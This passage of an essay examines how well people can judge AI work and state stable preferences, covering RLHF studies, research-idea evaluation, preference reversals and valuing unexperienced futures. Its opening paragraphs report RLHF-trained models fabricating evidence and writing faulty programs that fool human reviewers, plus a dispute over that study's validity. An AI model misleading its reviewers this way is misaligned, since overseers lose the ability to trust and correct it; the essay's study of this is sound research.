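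The reviewers were still trying, since they used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones. The trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test that a reviewer wrote. On the reading questions, reviewers also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence, so a designer cannot rely on reviewers to say when they are unable to judge an answer.

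A rise of this size can determine whether an agent should ask reviewers. If an agent's plans are bad two times out of three, and a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, it would do nothing without a reviewer. If reviewers approve 29.6 per cent of its bad plans, asking them is worthwhile as long as they refuse fewer than 41 per cent of the good ones. If they approve 47.9 per cent of the bad plans, that limit falls to about 4 per cent. On the reading questions, reviewers' overall error rate reached 58.5 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin, so no prior would make it sensible to defer to them.

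Researchers seriously dispute how the models came to be so misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward model in the reading task was never given the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained was given a passage cut so short that the right answer was impossible to work out in about 87 per cent of cases. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, and it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

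The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen whole passages either. The critics answer that the paper never mentions this choice, and that anyone training a real model would treat it as a bug. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

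The criticism of the training seems right, so the experiment is weak evidence that competent RLHF makes models this misleading. It is better evidence about how well reviewers can judge answers, however the arguments were produced. With the full passage and three minutes to check, reviewers still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a polished argument.

### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

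Some work, such as a research proposal, is hard to judge even for experts with no time limit, because the important facts do not exist yet. In one study, experts on language technology rated research ideas written by an AI system as more novel and more exciting than ideas written by other experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) later tested these ratings by having people carry out the ideas.

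Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen, without being told where it came from. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

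| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up scoring lower than the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

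Average scores can stay the same even when experts predict individual scores poorly, so the table doesn't show that experts judge human proposals well, although three of the four averages hardly moved. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before the work was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. For AI ideas, there was even a moderate tendency for the most exciting proposals to become the least exciting papers.

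The reviewers' comments help to explain this. Before seeing the results, many assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards they could see that some methods barely beat simpler ones, cost too much to run or had never been properly compared with others. Six of the AI proposals had also included large studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding these projects did not change the result.

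Models have improved enormously since 2024, so the ranking of human and AI ideas may well be out of date. In more recent work, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write in *TheoPhysEval* that current agents still lack physicists' "taste" in research problems and, when asked to propose new ones, tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They base this on their own experience and conversations, not measurements, and say that other researchers may have found otherwise. The difficulty for reviewers is likely to last longer than any particular ranking, because a better model can write a more attractive proposal without making the experiment's result easier to predict.

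### The case for trusting people's checks

These results could make people's judgment look worse than it is, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. People who could never solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one follows the rules. Wen and colleagues could count their reviewers' mistakes only because better checks existed. Several readers without a time limit had settled the right answer to each reading question, and each program had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average. On this view, the reviewers mainly needed more time and better tools, and there are many ways to help them.

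Machines can check some kinds of work. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step, however long the proof is. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved problems as famous as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a formal proof with that result. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the one they meant, but that takes far less work than following the argument.

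Their own study shows how well factual checking can work, even when the people doing it are wrong. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. The answers, usually numbers, were easy to verify and hard to guess. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the problems for an average of under $3 each.

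The agent at first seemed to do worse because the researchers marked it wrong on several problems where its answer differed from the official one. When they went back to the experts who had written those problems, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched the agent's answer every time.

Here people judged an agent that was better than they were at the task, got some of the judgements wrong and corrected them. They could correct them by checking against a standard that was independent of both them and the agent. An expert who doubts a result can redo the calculation, and the outcome does not depend on who does it or what they hoped to find.

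But the method has limits. The answers were easy to verify because an expert had already worked them out, which will not be true of the problems people most want an agent to solve. The experts rechecked their work because the agent disagreed with them. If the agent had made the same mistake, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck. A correct number may also come from a faulty argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of test problems that ask for derivations in theoretical physics, notes that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

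### What is missing when the question is about value

Suppose Alice approves a hotel room because she believes it faces the sea, but it faces a car park. This is a factual failure, because she was wrong about what she would get. Now suppose she knows everything relevant about the room, but approves it because the lobby impressed her and would have been happier somewhere plainer. This is an evaluative failure, because her answer departed from what she values even though she had the facts right.

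The rater in the software example has only the first problem, since she knows what each outcome is worth to her but is wrong about which one occurred. The reading and programming tasks had correct answers, and the experimenters gave the shoppers their requirements, so whether a television met them was a matter of fact. None of these experiments measured how often people are wrong about what is good for them, so we can learn little from their error rates about a value question, even one that seems to be on the same subject.

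The research ideas come closer to a value question, since "excitement" sounds like a value judgement. But much of the change in those scores had a factual cause, because reviewers were excited about a method they expected to work, and it did not. Many apparent value questions have a large factual part, which a designer can often separate out. Experiments and expert checks can test whether the plan that turns the sky orange would stop climate change and how it would affect harvests, so it would be a waste to put those questions to a vote along with whether a blue sky is worth giving up.

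The part that remains after this separation cannot be checked against an official answer or by redoing a calculation. Physicists have a shared sense of which problems are interesting, but Chandra and colleagues say it is far from a consensus. If an agent ranked a problem first and most physicists ranked it last, they could not settle the disagreement the way they settled the disputed calculations. The agent's ranking might reflect poor taste, or something physicists will appreciate in ten years. Arguing about it might change some physicists' minds, but that would not by itself show that their first view was mistaken.

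A person's own judgement once she knows the outcome is often the closest thing to an authoritative answer. This standard works well for choices such as which television to buy, but less well when living with the outcome changes her, because her later judgement may reflect what she has got used to.

### Tests a designer can run

The most direct way to test reviewers before relying on them is to have people judge a sample of plans, carry the plans out somewhere safe, and have people judge the results. The sample should include plans that the reviewers rejected, because otherwise the designer won't discover which rejections were wrong. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random, regardless of their scores. The designer should also compare the two sets of judgements plan by plan, since the averages alone would have made the experts in that study look like good judges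 of human ideas.

Many plans are too slow, expensive or dangerous to carry out as a test, so a designer can instead mix in plans with known flaws and count how many the reviewers approve. The mix should also include sound plans, especially if the agent is usually right and wrong refusals do most of the harm. To be 95 per cent sure that reviewers refuse less than 1.2 per cent of sound plans, which was confident Rob's limit, the designer would have to see them approve about 250 in a row.

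Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than real ones. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs. It did little better than chance on their own model, whose faults had arisen during RLHF. Human reviewers might show a similar difference, so it is safer to test them on mistakes the agent has really made, found by a slower check. The designer will need to collect new mistakes whenever the agent changes.

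The designer can also vary how much time reviewers get. Wen and colleagues did not do this, so we don't know how their reviewers would have done with thirty minutes instead of three. If errors fall steadily as reviewers get more time, the agent should ask fewer questions and leave more time for each. If errors level off well above zero, more time won't help, and the designer can try reviewers with more expertise or show them a fuller record of what the agent did. If the fuller record reduces errors, that suggests the reviewers had been rating how the work looked, like the rater with the log file.

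Much of this testing is unavailable for a pure value question. A designer can plant an error in the atmospheric chemistry of the orange-sky plan and count how many reviewers find it, but nobody can plant an error in the judgement that the plan is worth it without already knowing the right judgement. The designer can measure whether and by how much people's answers change with more time and information, but cannot score the new answers as right or wrong. The designer can still test whether the same people give the same answer when the question is reworded.

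## Checking whether people have a stable preference to report

Suppose Alice approves the orange-sky plan in March and rejects a reworded version in May, having learned nothing new. Rob cannot tell which answer was right, but he knows that they cannot both reflect what she values. Repeating a question therefore gives a designer some evidence about errors even when nobody knows the right answer.

That evidence can only count against people's answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question has one answer that fits what Alice values, and over many repetitions she departs from her usual answer 14 per cent of the time. Her error rate is 14 per cent if her usual answer is right and 86 per cent if it is wrong. Both rates exceed the 1.2 per cent that confident Rob could tolerate, so he should not defer to her. But if she always gave the same answer, he still wouldn't know whether it was right.

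### People who answer without having a view

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, usually about two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to the same side.

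Converse found that people's older answers predicted their next ones as well as recent answers did. If their opinions had been drifting, the recent answers should have predicted better. He showed that his results fit a population made up of people whose views never change and people who answer at random. The fit was virtually perfect on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It was somewhat poorer on other questions, where he suspected that a small number of people really had changed their minds.

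Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter a non-attitude. If random answers are equally likely to fall on either side, Converse's model gives an estimate of how common they are. Let a be the share of people who give the same answer twice and s the share who have a settled view. Then

a = s + (1 - s)/2, so s = 2a - 1

When 13 people in 20 repeat their answer, s is only 30 per cent. (Random answers that lean one way match more often. If 80 per cent of them are yes, they match 68 per cent of the time, and the formula overestimates s.)

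Identifying the people who have no view is harder. Suppose 20 people in 100 have a view and the other 80 answer by tossing a coin. About 20 of those 80 will give the same answer three times in a row, so about half of the people who look stable will have no view.

Badly written questions could explain unstable answers, so Converse looked at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much more stable, so the wording worked for people who already cared about the issue. Loyalty to a political party was also far more stable than any of the policy opinions. Kinder (2006) suggests in *Belief systems today* that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. That seems good advice for a designer too, because an agent will learn more by asking people about what they already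 care about.

### Preferences that depend on how one asks

Random answers at least tend to cancel out over a large group. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found answers that changed in a predictable direction. They asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Amount lost otherwise | Average result |
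|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 73 per cent of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair from which they had chosen the safe bet.

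Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random error could explain this. They assumed that each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, and found no error rates that fitted the data. The closest-fitting version would have made both kinds of mismatch equally common, but students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in 3.1 per cent. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they contradicted themselves.

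The likely explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it, usually by too little. The $16 prize therefore raises the price they give the long shot. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more.

These preferences can cost a person money. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $7 and the safe bet at $3.90, but would rather have the safe bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $3.90. The student is $3.10 poorer, has no bet, and should be willing to start again. In a smaller experiment with real payouts, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this trap. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected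 how they felt about the bets.

Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) recounts that two of them listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and still found reversals after correcting for these flaws. Later experiments eliminated the reversals by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

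Slovic concludes that people often have no existing ranking of the options, so they form a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. He expects it especially when options are complex and unfamiliar, and some of his examples are value questions. When people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, they tended to choose the air, but when they put a cash value on each, they tended to value the computer more. Forty-one per cent reversed their preference. Slovic's explanation is that people look for good reasons when they choose, and cleaner air offers nobler ones, but when they set a cash value, a computer brings familiar prices to mind.

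The gap can be very large. In another study he describes, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. An agent planning road safety could draw opposite conclusions from the two groups, and asking more people using either method would only make it more confident.

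RLHF developers face a similar decision between collecting comparisons and collecting ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people who made aesthetic judgements agreed with one another more when they compared pairs than when they scored items one at a time. Comparisons may therefore be less noisy, but the road safety example shows that people can agree in their choices and still express a different preference when asked another way.

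### The same patients, ten sessions in a row

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable people's answers are in life-and-death choices. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 such pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

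One controversial pair compared a patient of normal weight with an overweight one. The first would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants, had waited five years and would be able to work ten hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependant, had waited seven years and would be able to work thirty hours a week. Respondents gave the kidney to the first patient in about 63 per cent of answers.

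Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the answers requested. In the second study, people departed from their own usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of their answers on the three controversial pairs, and in 1 per cent or less on the three uncontroversial ones. The first study had only one pair that clearly divided people, and on that pair the figure was about 10 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases, but its tables show about 10 to 14.)

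Some people were much less stable than these averages. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs, and a few split their answers evenly on a controversial pair. The measure also makes unstable people look more stable than they are. Someone who tossed a coin at each of the twenty presentations of a pair would still seem to have a "usual" choice, and would make it about 59 per cent of the time on average.

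People changed their answers most when the two patients were close by their own standards. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight they gave to each detail, such as years of life gained, and then scored the patients with those weights. On the controversial pairs, larger gaps between the scores went with more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The method itself may have produced some of this correlation, since the estimates drew partly on the same unstable answers, but it makes sense that people would change their answers more on close calls.

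An agent trying to learn someone's values can learn the most about how she trades off one consideration against another from her choices between options she values almost equally, but her answers about those choices are also the least reliable.

A person may also change her answer because she is indifferent. If Alice likes two hotels equally, picking one on Monday and the other on Tuesday does no harm. Boerstler and colleagues accept that indifference could explain some of their results, but point out that the kidney patients are not indifferent to who is chosen. A hospital that trained a system on such answers could decide close cases based on a participant's mood on the day they answered.

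Preferences between chatbot replies can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

### Inconsistent raters in RLHF data

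Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether people's answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (which arise when someone misreads the task or the form is confusing), and genuine preferences, which may still be loosely formed.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers compared each person's scores for pairs of very similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

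Both figures depend heavily on which pairs count as similar. Software rated the similarity of the texts, and the cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM but only 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had scored the same request twice. When the researchers used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers themselves found that four of those pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the score. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. The study's most useful numbers probably come from the three pairs that do mean the same thing, where 29 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30.

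Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave different scores to identical replies to the same message. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

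This classification is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers relied largely on the content of each exchange. They called an answer a non-attitude if they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another, as with the greeting, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category. Only four of the 44 cases were about contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. Converse's survey is much better evidence that people lack views on difficult public questions.

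The study found that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms prompts. Here, raters counted as inconsistent if their scores for different requests on one theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with their scores for requests picked at random. Because this measure compares answers to different questions rather than repeated ones, a careful rater who distinguished minor privacy questions from serious ones could count as inconsistent.

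The verdicts also came from simulated panels of only five raters, so some would have flipped no matter which raters were removed. In an appendix analysis, the verdicts on 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The less consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. A developer who removed them might be removing noise or the people with more permissive values. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether such filtering improves the trained model.

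### Whether unstable answers are still useful

When someone's answers vary, what they show about her preference depends on why they vary. If she prefers reply A in 75 per cent of contexts, a defender of current practice can say that she has a weak preference for A, which a reward function can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right. She may waver, choosing A three times in four however the designer words the question. In that case, asking her again helps, and the majority of nine answers will be A about 95 per cent of the time. Or she may always choose A under three wordings and always choose B under a fourth. Then the 75 per cent depends only on how many wordings of each kind the designer wrote.

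PluriHarms includes three pairs of equivalent requests worded differently. In one pair, which asked how to find weaknesses in an app, 22 per cent of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the changes went in both directions, so the average moved by only 1 point. In another pair, which asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. A developer who had used only one version would not have discovered this.

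Developers could also use a richer error model, with separate error rates for each rater and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise scale mixes up answers that contain no information with answers that are informative as long as the wording stays the same. A more elaborate model could presumably include the effect of wording, but developers could estimate that effect only from data in which the wording varied, so they would have to run the rewording test anyway.

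Inattention probably explains some of the inconsistency. A bored rater could easily rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues supports this. The researchers discarded every session in which someone failed a check, and the people who wavered on controversial pairs were almost perfectly consistent on easy ones in the same sessions. These people also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, typically 8 seconds instead of 6. Careless people would presumably have answered faster and been inconsistent on the easy pairs too.

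### How to run the tests

Few researchers check whether people give the same answers when asked again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported this. It also notes that there is no agreement on how long to wait before repeating the questions. If the wait is too short, people remember what they said, and if it is too long, they may really have changed their minds.

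For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, in another session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That is enough to detect someone answering at random, who would match on 15 or more of 20 yes-or-no items only about 2 per cent of the time, but too few for finer distinctions. Someone who repeats 80 per cent of her answers on average would still match on fewer than 15 about one time in five. The repeated items should include some with obvious answers, to show how consistent an attentive person can be on the task.

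The designer should then reword some questions without changing what they ask. Replacing "harmful" with "dangerous" is a fair test, but replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" adds a criterion. Asking for both a choice and a rating is a stronger test, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals this way.

Reversing the order of the options is a very easy check. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) warns of a bias towards the more recent option when people compare audio clips, whereas *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no preference for the first or second of two written replies. It also found more disagreement among raters who kept going back and forth between the replies. A designer can record this sign of indecision without asking raters any extra questions.

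People also need a way to say that they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" greatly changed the distribution of answers. This option should be separate from "equally good", which tells an agent that it may choose either. But people can overuse "equally good". In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some people never declared a tie, while others declared one in a quarter of their comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group, which suggests that they were missing or avoiding real differences.

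Asking people to explain their answers is a poor substitute for these tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which raters compared two AI-written texts and later saw the one they had rejected presented as their choice. Each of 50 raters saw four of these swaps, and 39 never objected. Some gave reasons that fitted the text they had rejected.

The right response depends on how the answers change:

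| Pattern | Likely explanation | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time, however asked | A settled view | Learn from it, and check separately whether it could be mistaken |
| Random answers, even to easy items | Inattention or a confusing task | Fix the task or replace the rater |
| Random answers to this question only | No view, or indifference | Offer "no opinion" and "equally good", and do not treat the answer as a preference |
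| A steady lean under every wording | A weak preference or a close call | Ask more times and give the answer less weight |
| Different answers to different wordings | A constructed preference | Show both wordings together, or ask about each consideration separately |
| Different answers when the order changes | Attention to position | Use both orders equally often |
| One lasting change | A change of mind | Find out what caused it before using the newer answer |

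The last row matters because an answer can change for good or bad reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), another study of kidney allocation, also argues that different causes of change call for different treatment. If someone changes her answer after learning a relevant fact, the new answer should usually count, but the agent itself may have caused the change.

### Stable answers that are still mistaken

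None of these patterns shows that an answer is right. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both will pass every repetition test, but a developer who combines their answers is averaging responses to two different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing some raters about how they understood the criteria.

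People's answers can also become more consistent without better reflecting what they value. The harsh penalties that eliminated preference reversals gave people a reason to make their prices match their choices, but they could do so by changing either one. A designer who pays raters for consistency may teach them to remember their earlier answers or follow a simple rule, such as always preferring the longer reply.

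A preference may be stable because the person makes the same mistake each time. If Alice always turns down hotel rooms unlike any she has stayed in, she will keep doing so when Rob repeats the question, rewords it or reverses the order, even if she would have loved some of them. Rob can find out by persuading her to try one. People might be just as consistent about an orange sky because they picture the same sunset every time, but nobody has lived under one.

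## Asking about futures that nobody has experienced

Rob can persuade Alice to try an unfamiliar hotel, but he cannot let her try the orange sky. People also cannot try out a future in which human nature has changed, the population is a thousand times larger, or most minds are of a kind that does not exist yet. They will still answer questions about such futures, and a designer has to decide how to interpret the answers.

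### What a person cannot know beforehand

The philosopher Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a more familiar decision, whether to have a first child. Prospective parents commonly try to imagine what having a child would be like and compare that with staying childless. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way, whichever option they pick.

Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what red looks like, which no book could have taught her. Until then she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, or how intensely. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. She thinks having a first child is one too, and that for most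 people it is also personally transformative, because it changes their core preferences.

To choose by expected utility, a person has to put at least a rough value on each outcome, and Paul argues that a prospective parent has no rational basis for doing so. More cautious rules, such as avoiding the worst outcome, also need values. A diner who wants to avoid the worst meal can choose steak over fish because she has eaten good and bad versions of both. If she has never tasted anything like Vegemite, she cannot apply the rule to it. Listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as separate outcomes doesn't help, because she doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting it would be and could guess correctly only by luck.

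Paul's claim covers only choices based on what an outcome would be like for the person choosing. She sets moral reasons aside. Someone could reject the orange sky without imagining the colour, because they believe no generation should impose it on the next.

### Asking people who have been there

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that Mary cannot know what seeing red is like until she sees it, but argue that she can still estimate how much she would value it. Suppose a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience they have never had. Thousands have gone in, and all of them valued the experience greatly. Mary has excellent reason to go in too, though she has no idea what will happen. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know that they should avoid it.

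Dougherty and colleagues describe two sources of evidence besides testimony. Mary can watch how others behave, as anyone can see that a dog racing around a beach is happy without knowing what it is like to be a dog. She can also reason from similar experiences. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children knows something about how he would find parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. A first date could lead to parenthood, so nobody could rationally decide whether to accept one.

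Paul has replied that a person who relies on testimony is no longer choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires her to assign the value herself. This objection seems weak as advice for an agent because, as Dougherty and colleagues point out, someone can aim to satisfy her own preferences while using other people's reports as evidence about those preferences.

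Mixed reports are harder to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains a difficulty that the philosopher Sarah Moss raised. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in cannot simply adopt the figure of one half, and there may be other divisions that nobody has noticed. Dougherty and colleagues agree that sparse or messy evidence makes these decisions difficult, but regard this as a general problem, not one specific to new experiences.

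Rob can often do better on Alice's decisions by asking someone else. If she is considering parenthood, he can consult parents who resemble her. But nobody has lived under the orange sky, so he has no one to consult or observe except people who have experienced something similar. People who have lived through months of wildfire smoke or a polar winter know something relevant, but they all expected the ordinary sky to return.

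### When the outcome changes the person judging it

A person who has lived through a change may judge it by values that the change gave her. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows why asking her both before and after isn't enough. He imagines two people deciding whether to adopt a child, and gives each life a number for how much they value it at the time.

| | Remaining child-free | Becoming a parent |
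|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Either person would keep their earlier values if they stayed child-free. The unhappy parent wants to adopt beforehand and is still glad of it afterwards, so an agent that asked him at both times would get a yes each time. Yet adopting takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12.

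Pettigrew's solution is to treat the choice as one that the present self makes on behalf of all the person's selves, past, present and future. Each outcome gets a weighted average of the values that those selves would give it. With a weight of three quarters on the present self and one quarter on the future self, adopting is worth

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38

to the happy parent, against 12 for staying child-free. For the unhappy parent it is worth 99, against 120. In both cases, the result is the opposite of what the person would have answered beforehand.

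An agent doesn't need to know the weights exactly, because in these examples any weight above about 7 per cent on the future self leads to the same two decisions. It matters more whether the two selves use the same scale. If the happy parent has just started using bigger numbers, so that his 128 is worth 12.8 on the old scale, the value of adopting comes to 9.2 and he should stay child-free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons between selves are difficult. The encyclopedia also reports Paul's objection that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

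That objection is much weaker for the orange sky, because most of those who would live under it really are other people. Many would never have known a blue sky and might be perfectly content. Somebody would have to decide how much their contentment counts against the loss to people alive now, and a survey of present preferences can't settle that unless people have already thought about it.

### Putting a price on nature

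Economists have argued for decades about a practical version of this problem. Many people care about wild places they will never visit, but no market sets a price on that concern. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe an environmental change and ask what people would pay to bring it about or prevent it. Large sums came to depend on the method after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. A survey for the state put the loss to the American public at about $2.8 billion.

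In an Exxon-funded study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people at shopping centres in Atlanta what their household would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. They told separate groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by only a tenth. People may have been valuing the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, whatever its size. Defenders of the survey method blamed the questionnaire, which also described the birds as a share of the whole population. Even the largest number was only about 2 per cent, so all three losses could have sounded small.

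Richard Carson and colleagues got a different result in Australia, where the government was considering a mine in an area surrounded by Kakadu National Park. Interviewers showed people photographs and described either minor or major damage. The median person would pay about 53 Australian dollars a year for ten years to prevent minor damage and about 124 to prevent major damage.

It is hard to say whether 124 is enough. Economic theory implies that preventing more damage shouldn't be worth less, but it doesn't determine how much more. A survey can therefore fail a test of scope, meaning sensitivity to size, but passing doesn't show that the prices are right.

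In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow accepted the method under strict conditions. It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, reminders of what else the money could buy and an option not to vote. It would treat a survey as unreliable if the answers varied too little with the scale of the damage. The panel thought that surveys meeting its standards could give courts a starting point for assessing damages.

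The economist Jerry Hausman had been a critic since the Exxon Valdez dispute, and in 2012 he called the method hopeless. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, and that they demand far more to give something up than they would offer to get it. He also wanted surveys to pass a stricter test than sensitivity to scope. What people would pay for one lake, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, should equal what they would pay for both. Because researchers rarely run this test and surveys do badly on it, he concluded that courts and governments would be better off with no number.

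Timothy Haab and colleagues replied in 2013 that Hausman had reviewed the evidence selectively and that it was too early to dismiss surveys, though they did not claim to have settled the matter. Their view seems the fairer reading of the two price studies above. Careful design can make answers respond to what is at stake, but after decades of work researchers still have no independent measure of what an unvisited wilderness is worth to people to check those answers against. These surveys also concern birds, lakes and parks, which people know, unlike futures that nobody has experienced.

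### Judging populations and the far future

People's answers about how many people should exist conflict even when the wording of the question stays the same. In nine experiments with nearly 5,800 participants, reported by Lucius Caviola and colleagues in 2022, people preferred populations with more total happiness and also populations with higher average happiness. These preferences can conflict, since a hundred people with a happiness of 5 have a higher total than ten people with a happiness of 10, but a lower average.

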